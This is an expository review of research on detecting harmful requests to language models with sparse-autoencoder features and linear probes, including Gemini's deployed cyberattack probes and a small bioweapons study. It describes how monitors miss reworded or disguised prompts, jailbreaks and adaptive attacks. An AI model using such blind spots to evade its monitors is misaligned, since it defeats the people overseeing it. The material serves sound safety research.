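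In some fields, harmful and harmless requests also look nearly the same. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems. They therefore train and test their detectors on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Testing a detector only against easy prompts, such as cooking questions, would greatly overstate how well it works.

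### How often a feature misses relevant text

A feature can also fail to activate on relevant text. Its sensitivity is the share of relevant texts on which it is active. Measuring this requires deciding which texts are relevant, and the obvious way is to use the feature's written description. An early attempt in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) filtered an existing dataset for passages that matched the description. But when a feature is inactive on a matching passage, it is hard to tell with this method whether the feature has a gap or the description is wrong.

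Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure a feature's sensitivity without using a description of it. They ran 2 million tokens of text through a model and collected 15 short snippets on which the feature was active. Ten were the strongest examples, and the other five were a sample that favored stronger activations. They marked the active tokens in the snippets and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of new texts on which it is active. For example, a watermelon feature that is active on nine out of ten new sentences about watermelons scores 0.9.

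For the Gemma Scope dictionaries on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with 1 million. Sensitivity also fell with size in SAEBench, a public collection of smaller dictionaries, across two models and seven SAE designs, including the Matryoshka design, which was designed to solve problems of scale. A larger dictionary is more likely to have a feature for a narrow danger, but its features miss more of the text they should respond to, partly because of feature absorption.

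A feature with a clear label can still have low sensitivity. In one dictionary of 1 million features, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were to blame, the researchers rated 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts, without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. The new texts may still explain some failures. Eight of the well-labeled features were active on none of the new texts, and for three of them the reason may be that the key word came at the very beginning, with no context before it.

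These averages probably overstate the sensitivity of danger features. The researchers needed 15 examples of each feature from 2 million tokens, so they left out any feature active less than about once in 133,000 tokens, which would almost certainly exclude a feature for one nerve agent. They also shortened each feature's examples and dropped the feature if it was inactive on more than 10% of them. Together the two filters removed 51% of features from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% from the largest. On the SAEBench dictionaries, filtering raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of that rise is justified, because a feature that needs a long context will fail on a short text whatever its quality. But a monitor would also have to work with the features the filters removed.

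The new texts also imitate the feature's own examples as closely as possible, whereas someone trying to get past a monitor would avoid resembling them. Sensitivity in this sense therefore measures how well the feature detects requests from users who aren't trying to evade it.

A false alarm from a monitor leads to a second look or an annoyed user, but a miss means the model may answer a dangerous request without anybody finding out. The user can also try again. If a feature misses 14% of relevant texts and each rewording is an independent chance, someone who tries five wordings has a 53% chance of at least one miss ($1 - 0.86^5$). Using several features helps. Two features that each miss 14% would both miss only 2% if their misses were independent, but they probably aren't, since the same odd wording could keep both from activating.

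### Classifiers on features and classifiers on raw activity

The natural next step is to let a classifier combine many features. It needs a set of prompts that people have already labeled as harmful or harmless. Training then finds a weight $v_i$ for each feature and a constant $c$, and the score for a prompt is

$$s_{\text{features}} = c + \sum_i v_i\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The alternative does without the SAE and gives a weight to each entry of the residual stream:

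$$s_{\text{direct}} = b + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

Researchers call such classifiers linear probes. The direct probe is simpler and takes less compute, so the SAE is only worth using if it has some other advantage. Researchers hoped that a feature probe would generalize better. A direct probe can pick up any accidental pattern in its training prompts, whereas a probe restricted to a few meaningful features, such as violence or deception, should pick up fewer.

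Most of the studies report AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms in practice.

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) describes Anthropic's experiments with bioweapons prompts. The researchers asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting. They trained both kinds of probe on synthetic prompts, then tested them on other synthetic sets and one "human" set. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with SAEs whose training text included extra biology.

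The two kinds of probe performed similarly. On the synthetic prompts, the feature probe matched or slightly beat the direct probe, which uses raw activity, but only with max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt instead of its activation at the last token. On the human set, the direct probe did slightly better for Sonnet. The feature probe had its clearest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. It scored 0.96 on these, compared with 0.90 for the direct probe. In one example, a biology student asked about the after-effects of pneumonia. The direct probe's label changed when the same question was written in text-message shorthand, while the feature probe labeled both versions harmless.

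Features were also useful for finding mistakes in the training data. One feature with a large weight toward "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which were accidentally more common in the harmless synthetic prompts. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, both probes classified almost all of the 900 results as harmless. As a control, they added phrases chosen by inspecting the direct probe's largest weights, and most of the prompts were still classified as harmful. Both probes had learned to associate academic formatting instructions with harmlessness, but the features made this error much easier to discover.

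The group also built a small decision tree from three features, which concerned dangerous pathogens, aerosols and keeping a pathogen viable. A scientist studying how influenza spreads could easily mention all three topics. The tree appears to detect a combination of topics that was common among the harmful training prompts.

### Google DeepMind's test of harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful intent in general, and designed their data to separate harmful requests from text that only looks harmful. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks and kept the label "harmful" even if the model went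 on to comply. They also put alarming text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words, and labeled those prompts harmless.

The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts that came from other datasets and were unlike the training data. They included two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that were not in the training prompts, along with questions that chat models often refuse by mistake.

A direct probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single SAE feature couldn't properly separate even the training prompts. Probes using up to about 20 SAE features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

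Part of the gap comes from information that the SAE throws away. The group also trained a probe on the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. By the decoder formula,

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i})$$

so this is a feature probe that may use every feature. Limiting the number of features therefore can't explain its losses. Compared with the raw activity, the score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on new ones with the original Gemma Scope SAE and by 0.039 after fine-tuning. Some of what identifies harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts seems to lie in the reconstruction error.

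Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly biased against SAEs. While looking at SAE features that separated the two training sets, they noticed one for question marks, which appeared because only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned the data before the final comparison, so the direct probe also benefited from a correction they had made using an SAE.

The group used this result, along with other negative findings on SAEs, to justify giving SAE research lower priority. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs decompose a model's activity well. He argued that even a perfect decomposition might not make sparse probes generalize better, because that depends on whether restricting a classifier to a few concepts improves it. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that he would have accepted slightly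 worse performance, but that a large gap suggests the SAE didn't find the right concepts.

Marks's objection doesn't change much for monitoring, because the direct probe still caught more. But it affects what we can conclude about danger features. "Harmful intent" may be a category that people impose and that the model builds from many smaller concepts, in which case a dictionary could be accurate and still have no single feature for it.

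Marks would prefer a test in which people decide which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. Bricken and colleagues had tried a small version of this by removing the academic-formatting feature and retraining the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic sets, which probably shared the accidental pattern, but hardly changed on the human set.

### A larger replication

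A broader test gives a lower score than 0.999, which suggests that detecting harmful intent is not a solved problem. Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts for *When Benchmarks Lie*. He works at Zenity, a security company. His broad "malicious" class includes harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email.

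He trained each probe on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one he had left out. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a probe could otherwise get the right answer by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. On Llama 3.1 8B, the direct probe scored 0.996 on prompts from familiar datasets and 0.912 on new datasets, where the feature probe scored 0.838. The direct probe used raw activity from a later layer than the SAE, but raw activity from the SAE's layer was marginally more accurate, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference.

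Fomin also measured how much each feature's weight depends on particular datasets. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, then the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full classifier and never drops below 1.9 when any one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.95 and it probably tracks something real. If the weight falls to 0.2 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.1 and the feature was mostly a sign of that dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the top SAE features were shortcuts, depending on the model. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time from SAE features and 89% of the time from raw activity. These results count against the idea that meaningful features protect a classifier from accidental patterns,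 because a feature such as "looks like an office email" is meaningful but can still be an accidental pattern.

Other papers also report weaknesses in SAE probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes under scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts in the data. By Fomin's count, their SAE probes did worse than direct probes, which use the model's raw activity, in 98% of settings across 113 tasks. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes a change to SAE training that improves performance on unfamiliar data, but direct probes still do better. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that direct probes and SAEs each fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. A new request that combines an ordinary laboratory technique with an unusual target would be one example.

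### Why Anthropic's result looks different

Differences in the test data explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Anthropic's features had their largest advantage over the direct probe when prompts kept the same meaning but changed language or encoding. Many SAE features respond to the same concept in several languages, which helps probes built on them in such tests. Features had no such advantage when DeepMind and Fomin changed the datasets and attacks. The direct probe was also slightly ahead on Anthropic's human dataset, which fits these later results. Including extra biology text in Anthropic's SAE training helped on the synthetic datasets, though DeepMind saw no significant gain from adding its probe's prompts to SAE training.

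Pooling over tokens explains some of the rest. Features won on Anthropic's synthetic prompts because of max-pooling. In DeepMind's tests, max-pooling gave only a small advantage over using the token that ends the user's turn, probably because Gemma has already gathered the relevant information there. Pooling may help more with biology prompts because their relevant details can be spread over several sentences.

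Anthropic's comparison probably used a weaker baseline than it could have. Bricken and colleagues suggested that both of their methods could be improved by something like an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight instead of following a fixed rule. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested attention probes on raw activity, the apparent advantage of SAEs on multi-token inputs disappeared. None of these studies tested whether attention probes would also close the gap on translated prompts.

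Goodfire, a company that used SAE probes to detect personal data, argues that earlier evaluations may underrate SAEs because they relied on clean labels and small shifts in the data. This criticism is reasonable for some benchmarks but less convincing for dangerous requests, where Fomin tested large shifts and the direct probe still performed better.

### A test in which disguised harm counts as harmless

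Yeo and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the findings above, with a feature probe scoring higher than a direct probe. They trained both probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on plain and disguised harmful prompts. The feature probe used only refusal features, 7 for Gemma 2 2B and 10 for Llama 3.1 8B. Its average accuracy was 0.86 on Gemma, compared with 0.68 for the direct probe, and 0.75 on Llama, compared with 0.51. These accuracies aren't comparable with the AUROC scores above.

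The scoring explains this surprising result. The disguised prompts were harmful requests reworded to look innocent, and the test included only those the model had complied with. According to the paper's text, a good probe should classify them as *harmless*. The control results are consistent with this. On Gemma, the "random" probe got 0% of the plain harmful prompts right and 100% of the disguised ones, as it would if it always answered "harmless" and that was the correct answer for disguised prompts. On Llama, the random probe scored 99% and 1%, as it would if it almost always answered "harmful".

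So the score follows the model's own reaction. Both probes saw the same prompts, and it is easy to work out how often each one flagged a prompt as harmful:

| Probe | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Published average | Average if all should be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, direct | 85% | 48% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gemma, refusal features | 88% | 15% | 0.86 | 0.52 |
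| Llama, direct | 97% | 97% | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Llama, refusal features | 83% | 34% | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The direct probe catches the most harmful requests on both models. But the test in the last column contained no harmless prompts, so a probe that flagged everything would score 1.0, and Llama's direct probe may be flagging too much.

The published result does show that refusal features carry a clear signal of whether the model is about to refuse. This is partly by design, because the group selected features that affected refusal and disguised prompts that the model didn't refuse. A monitor that relied on refusal features would tend to miss successful jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by still labelling successful jailbreaks "harmful". Combining refusal features with a direct probe for harmfulness could be more useful than using either alone. If the probe classifies a prompt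 as harmful while the refusal features are inactive, the model may be about to help with something it should refuse. Yeo and colleagues didn't test this.

### What Google runs in deployment

Google DeepMind now uses probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. According to Kramár and colleagues, the probes work directly on the model's raw activations, without an SAE. Because the model computes these activations anyway, the probes cost almost nothing to run, whereas checking every request with a second language model of similar size could double the cost.

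The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, largely because of how token scores were pooled. If a probe scores 20 harmful tokens in a document at 5 and the other 9,980 at −1, the average is about −0.99, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 5. The group's new designs take the maximum over tokens, or over averages of short runs of tokens, and worked better on long inputs. The group also chose thresholds using a weighted error that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

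The best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to judge the request. Combining a probe with a language model did better still. In the combined system, requests with very low probe scores pass, those with very high scores are flagged, and only the uncertain cases go to the language model. This system missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, while using it for fewer than 10% of requests, though the error bars are wide.

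Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which someone keeps changing a prompt until it gets past the monitor.

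## Does a stronger activation mean more dangerous content?

A company that monitors a chatbot would like to rank requests by how dangerous they are, so that it can deal with the worst ones first. An SAE feature has an activation value on every token, and whether that value can serve as a danger score depends on what a high activation means. It could mean that the feature's concept is more clearly present in the text, that the content is more severe, or that the feature has more influence on what the model writes.

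A feature can easily be more active on less dangerous text. An encyclopedia article on biological warfare is clearly about biological weapons, but it is far less dangerous than a short technical question from someone building such a weapon. A bioweapons feature could also be very active on the article without affecting the model's summary of it.

Suppose researchers measured an explosives feature's average activation on four kinds of prompt, each more severe than the last. The numbers here are invented.

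| Severity tier | Subject of the prompts | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety rules for a public fireworks display | 1.0 |
| 2 | Making fireworks at home without a license | 3.0 |
| 3 | Making a bomb to destroy an empty shed | 3.2 |
| 4 | Making a bomb to attack a crowd | 3.1 |

An alarm threshold of 2 would separate the safety rules from everything else. But the attack on a crowd scores slightly lower than the attack on a shed, and both score about the same as homemade fireworks, so the feature responds to danger without measuring how severe it is. The correlation between tier and activation is still 0.80, but nearly all of it comes from the jump between tiers 1 and 2. A paper that reported only the correlation would make the feature look like a good severity scale.

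### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use prompts on the same subject, similar in length and wording, that differ only in how much harm a full answer could do. Otherwise the feature may be responding to something that merely accompanies severity. In the table above, for example, the word "bomb" appears only in the two highest tiers, so a feature for that word would seem to track severity. People would also need to rate the prompts for severity without seeing the activations, and researchers would need to choose the feature on one set of prompts and test it on another.

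The researchers would also have to state how they combine many token activations into one score. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on three tokens of a 10-token prompt, 3 on eight tokens of a 40-token prompt, and zero on the rest. The short prompt has the higher maximum (4 against 3) and the higher average (1.2 against 0.6), but the long one has the higher total (24 against 12). Researchers who chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore rank either prompt higher.

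Templeton and colleagues found that several features in Claude 3 Sonnet were strongly active on the token that marks the start of the text, regardless of what followed. Taking the maximum over all tokens could pick up that value by mistake. They also found that the California feature was most active on the text after the word "California", rather than on the word itself, so measuring a danger feature only on the dangerous word could miss its peak.

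Feature absorption could also weaken a broad weapons feature's activation on the most dangerous prompts, so a test should record the related narrow features as well.

Activations of different features also aren't on a common scale. The classifier in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* deals with this by dividing each feature's activation by its typical size over the training prompts:

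$$\tilde{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\text{average of } a_i^2}$$

If one feature has a typical size of 10 and an activation of 12, its rescaled value is 1.2. Another feature with a typical size of 0.5 and an activation of 2 has a rescaled value of 4, so it is much more active relative to its typical size. Rescaling makes the features comparable in size, but a value of 4 on one feature doesn't necessarily mean more dangerous content than a value of 1.2 on another.

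### Strong and weak activations of the same feature

The best evidence on what activation strength means comes from the exercise in which Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade feature descriptions. The full scale was:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
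| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text nearby |
| 3 | It clearly identifies the highlighted text |

The four features concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, famous monuments and transport infrastructure. Their descriptions fit strong activations better than weak ones, which supports the idea that a higher activation means the concept is more clearly present. The exercise can't show whether a higher activation means more dangerous content, because the scale measures relevance and none of the four subjects is dangerous.

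Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor fit at low activation. The model might use activation strength to represent its confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. The transport feature, for instance, was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. Other possible explanations include an imperfect SAE, interference between overlapping directions, and a slightly inaccurate description of the feature.

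Severity isn't on their list, but activation may partly track it by accident when a feature's clearest examples are also extreme, such as massacres for a violence feature. The hate features in Claude show why activation is an unreliable measure of severity. Their strongest examples are often openly racist rants, but Templeton and colleagues say in a footnote that weaker activations can sometimes correspond to subtler and more insidious discrimination. A polite memo explaining how to turn down job applicants from one ethnic group could do more damage than a string of insults, yet a score based on this kind of feature might rank it lower. The footnote gives no measurements, so it is unclear how common this is.

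The bioweapons feature, with its security briefings, points the same way, since its strongest examples needn't contain anything that would help an attacker.

Robert Huben (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected to naming features after their strongest examples. He compared the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" to calling water "the drowning liquid". From Anthropic's graph for that feature, he estimated by eye that fewer than 10% of its activations were strong enough for the name to fit. Claude 3 Opus had rated the bridge irrelevant to the typical passage where the feature was active.

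Huben also argued that Anthropic's feature display hides this. The examples come from evenly spaced bands between zero and the maximum activation, so a band that contains 0.4% of a feature's activations gets as much space as one that contains most of them. He suggested printing the share of activations next to each band, which would be an easy improvement.

Anyone setting a monitor's threshold therefore has to choose between false alarms and missed cases. Huben's example was a system that shuts down an AI when its "code error" feature is too active. It would react to many things that aren't code errors if the threshold were low, and miss real errors if it were high. The same would apply to a bioweapons feature. Nobody seems to have published a graph like Anthropic's for a danger feature, though, so it is unknown how much of its activity is off topic.

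A commenter who had worked on SAEs with Huben agreed that the strongest examples shouldn't define a feature, but thought that counting every activation equally was also misleading, because removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. He proposed weighting each activation by its size. Suppose a feature is active 90 times at 0.5 on unrelated text and 10 times at 8 on the bridge. The name fits only 10% of the activations but 64% of the total activity ($80/125$). He also warned that several weakly active features might together represent something like deception. Huben replied that it might help to ignore activations below about half the maximum. That would make the names more accurate, but a monitor that did this would discard the range in which subtler content may appear.

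### Activation and influence on the output

Activation is also a poor guide to which features matter most for a reply. Templeton and colleagues found that the effect of ablating a feature had a correlation of only about 0.12 with its activation, compared with 0.81 with its attribution. Activation therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in the effect, and attribution for about 66% (the squares of the correlations). The test used two prompts, neither of them about anything harmful.

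One was the sentence about Kobe Bryant. In the other, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels" with "sad" or "happy". The two features with the most influence on its answer were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Among features that were not active on the start token, the most active was also the one for wanting to be alone, but the next two were for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". Those two reflected the sentence's wording and explained little about why the model expected "sad".

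These correlations compare different features on the same text, so a single feature may still matter more when it is more active. A feature's attribution is $a_i\,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$. A feature with an activation of 6 and $\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}$ of 0.01 has an attribution of 0.06, while one with an activation of 1.5 and $\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}$ of 0.4 has an attribution of 0.6. But if $\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}$ stays the same, doubling a feature's activation doubles its attribution. This fits Templeton and colleagues' remark that the largest activations have the most impact on behavior. So the most active danger feature on a request may contribute nothing to the refusal, but a feature that does contribute may contribute more when it is more active.

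Pushing a feature far enough can break even that relationship. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that activates most strongly on text containing an AI's disclaimer that it is an AI. Without intervention, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. Adding more of the feature should have kept that rate high, but the largest push lowered it to 0%. At about half that push, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. The change of voice was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where pushing a similar feature in the negative direction produced replies in a collective "we".

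The label "AI disclaimer" therefore described the feature over only part of its range. It is hard to say how often this happens. A Qwen feature for humans creating art changed the output steadily in one direction, and a search of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say this is because the model's text had already deteriorated at the strengths where a switch might appear. The pushes were also large. The one that produced the philosopher's voice was about a third of the stream's average length, so ordinary text may never produce anything similar.

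Measuring influence by ablation also has a problem, described in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). Delisle and Tan trained SAEs several times on the same model from different random starting points and checked whether the 50 features with the largest ablation effects reappeared. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

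This happens because a few extremely large values in the model's activations, often at the first token, make most of the variance lie along a single direction. Each SAE builds that direction from a different set of features whose other parts cancel out. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and damages the output, so the feature looks important even though it is an accident of training.

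This problem probably doesn't affect the correlations from Claude. In all eight models Delisle and Tan tested, SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on activation size, the design Anthropic used, reproduced 95% to 100% of their top 50 features. The two Gemma 2 models also did well with the TopK design, at 87% and 92%. But Delisle and Tan didn't test Claude. Researchers who rank danger features by ablation in Qwen or Llama have more reason to check for it.

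A severity scale based on one feature also works only if the next dictionary contains that feature. Huben compared the lists of safety-related features from Claude's dictionaries and found that only 7 of the 22 features from the 1-million-feature dictionary had a counterpart in the 34-million-feature one. A commenter pointed out that the lists are incomplete and was 80% confident that a proper search would find more counterparts. That seems likely, given how few of the features Anthropic inspected.

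### Can activations be reduced to on or off?

If a model worked just as well with every feature either on or off, activation strength couldn't be encoding information about severity or anything else the model needed. An appendix to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that researchers who show that a feature is active exactly when a concept is present must also explain why it activates as strongly as it does, or show that the strength doesn't matter.

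The paper tests this without SAEs, on models in which most weights are zero. It replaces each internal value with one of two numbers, depending on whether the value is above or below a threshold, and tries thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between the lowest and highest values. The models could often still do their tasks. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, those with more parameters generally tolerated the replacement better, though the results were very noisy.

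Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried something similar with SAEs and transcoders in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They kept the $k$ most active features on each token, as in TopK, then set those activations to 1. Each feature could then contribute only one fixed vector, however clearly its concept was present. They trained both these dictionaries and ordinary ones with graded activations on SmolLM2, a family of small language models.

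Putting a binary dictionary into the model raised its prediction error more than putting in a graded one, so activation strength carries information that the model uses. The researchers also had Llama 3.1 write descriptions of 400 features from each dictionary and then judge, from a description alone, where the feature would be active. Binary features scored as well or better when every feature counted equally, but the advantage disappeared when the score gave more weight to features that are active more often. Some binary features were active very often, one on more than half of all tokens, and had no clear meaning. No graded feature was active on more than 10% of tokens.

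Quirke and colleagues suspect that the SAE moved information from weak activations into these constantly active features. In the top seven tenths of its range, one graded feature was active inside the documentation of Python programs, but its weaker activations occurred in all sorts of unrelated text. If a danger feature behaved this way, a low activation wouldn't indicate mild danger and might have nothing to do with danger.

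Knowing whether a feature is active may be enough to detect a concept. After fine-tuning, classifiers that used a few binary features did better than classifiers that used graded ones at three of the four layers tested. At layer 9, for example, they scored 67.8 against 60.4. The invented explosives feature is likewise a useful detector, even though the differences among its higher activations are uninformative.

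*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its binary dictionaries rebuilt the model's activity about as accurately as the alternatives it compared them with. This result is more favorable than that of Quirke and colleagues, and the training method may explain the difference, because it limits how much information the features carry across a batch of examples. It is therefore unsettled whether binary features must lose information. None of these studies looked at dangerous content, so even a clear loss wouldn't show that the missing information was about severity.

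### Studies that grade danger

No published study appears to measure an SAE danger feature on prompts that are graded by severity and share the same subject, though a small or recent one may exist. Most safety datasets can't be used for this because they have only two classes. The classifier in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, was trained on 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts. A high score means that a prompt resembles the harmful ones, and a prompt about a minor crime can resemble them as closely as one about a catastrophic crime.

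*Calling the Bluff* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful conversations, sorts conversations into five levels of severity. A simple linear classifier picks the right level about 91.5% of the time, outperforming the more elaborate system that the paper proposes. The classifier reads the internal activity of a general-purpose text model that was not trained for this task. So a model's activity can contain information about severity that a simple classifier can read, but the classifier used raw activity, not SAE features.

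*Calling the Bluff* explains the result by suggesting that severity corresponds to the intensity and emotional charge of the text, which models learn from news, social media and fiction. This is a conjecture, but a plausible one for threats and abuse. The result may not apply to requests for weapons, which can be dangerous without being emotional. A calm question about synthesizing a nerve agent is much more dangerous than a furious message about a neighbor's dog.

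### BioRefusalAudit

*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) is a small study, but it comes closest to testing SAE features against levels of danger. It used 75 biology prompts in three tiers: 23 on benign biology, 30 on dual-use biology (research that could help or harm people) and 22 that DeLeeuw called hazard-adjacent. He wrote every prompt to be something a person could say in a university lecture. The main experiment ran Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12.

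DeLeeuw wanted to know whether a model's refusal matches what is happening inside it. For each reply, a group of automated judges decided how far it was a refusal, a full answer, a partial answer, a hedge or an evasion, which gives a list of five numbers, $\mathbf{s}$. The SAE gave the average activity of its features while the model wrote the reply. DeLeeuw sorted selected features into five categories, covering biology, hazards, refusal, hedging and deception, which gives a second list, $\mathbf{f}$. His divergence score is

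$$D = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{f},\ T^{\top}\mathbf{s})$$

Here $T$ is a table of 25 numbers, estimated from examples, that converts the kind of reply into the expected feature activity. The cosine compares the directions of the expected and actual lists. $D$ is 0 when the directions match and reaches its maximum of 2 when they are opposite.

With only two categories, the expected values for a refusal might be 0.8 for refusal features and 0.2 for hazard features. If the actual values are 0.4 and 0.6, the cosine is 0.74 and $D$ is 0.26. Doubling the actual values to 0.8 and 1.2 would leave $D$ at 0.26, because the direction wouldn't change. $D$ therefore measures the mismatch between the reply and the features, regardless of how active the features are overall, so it can't directly show whether more dangerous content causes stronger activation.

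The averages for the three tiers look rather like the invented explosives feature:

| Tier | Prompts | 95% interval for the mean of $D$ | Answered | Hedged | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign biology | 23 | 0.392 to 0.548 (mean 0.467) | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Dual-use | 30 | 0.612 to 0.697 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Hazard-adjacent | 22 | 0.619 to 0.715 (mean 0.669) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Benign prompts are clearly separate from the rest, but the intervals for dual-use and hazard-adjacent prompts overlap almost completely, so at best $D$ distinguished ordinary biology from everything else.

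DeLeeuw then ran a second set of 100 prompts per tier. Many of the original prompts had described a category of request instead of asking for something, and he suspected that this caused the hedging. With explicit requests, Gemma 2 refused 67% of the hazard-adjacent prompts and answered the other 33%. $D$ averaged 0.473 for benign, 0.675 for dual-use and 0.714 for hazard-adjacent prompts. The averages rise in the expected order, but the dual-use and hazard-adjacent tiers differ by only 0.039. Within the hazard-adjacent tier, changing the framing moved the average by nearly as much, from 0.698 for obscurely worded prompts to 0.733 for educational ones, so a fair test keeps the wording constant.

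In the second set, DeLeeuw's software flagged any reply in which the model complied while refusal-related features were active. It flagged 82 of the 100 benign prompts, 76 of the dual-use ones and 33 of the hazard-adjacent ones. The model answered 84, 76 and 33 prompts in those tiers, so these features seem to have been active in nearly every answer, however harmless the question. DeLeeuw suggests that they may be detecting biology in general.

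Another flag marked replies in which hazard features stayed active during a refusal. Its counts rise with the tiers (5, 19 and 39), but this is weak evidence of grading because the number of refusals also rises (16, 24 and 67). If the flag applied only to refusals, as its name implies, the rates are 31%, 79% and 58%, with the highest in the middle tier.

Other problems make it hard to draw conclusions from the separation between tiers. DeLeeuw chose the features by how well their activity distinguished high-tier from low-tier samples, so some separation was likely whatever the features represent. He found that many of their descriptions concerned general technical or governance vocabulary. He also estimated $T$ from the same 75 prompts he used for the main results. When he estimated it from prompts with a different framing, the order of the tiers reversed, with a large difference between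 them (0.967 standard deviations). A bug had also mislabeled 29 of the 75 replies as refusals. He corrected the labels but reports that $D$ didn't change, which is hard to explain because the labels are an input to $D$.

DeLeeuw's cleanest result probably comes entirely from the label for whether the model answered or refused, which is part of the formula for $D$. He trained a new SAE for Gemma 4 E2B, another small Google model, and found that $D$ averaged 0.896 for the 59 prompts the model answered and 0.249 for the 16 it refused, with no overlap. He takes this as a sign that $D$ can tell the two kinds of reply apart from internal activity. But within each group, $D$ hardly varied, with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.004. It should have varied more if the feature categories had responded to the difference between harmless and hazardous biology. The five category scores were probably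 nearly the same for every prompt.

DeLeeuw acknowledges most of these limits and calls the scores a proof of concept. He built the project alone over a hackathon weekend, mostly on an ordinary graphics card. The event's judges reviewed it, but no journal has.

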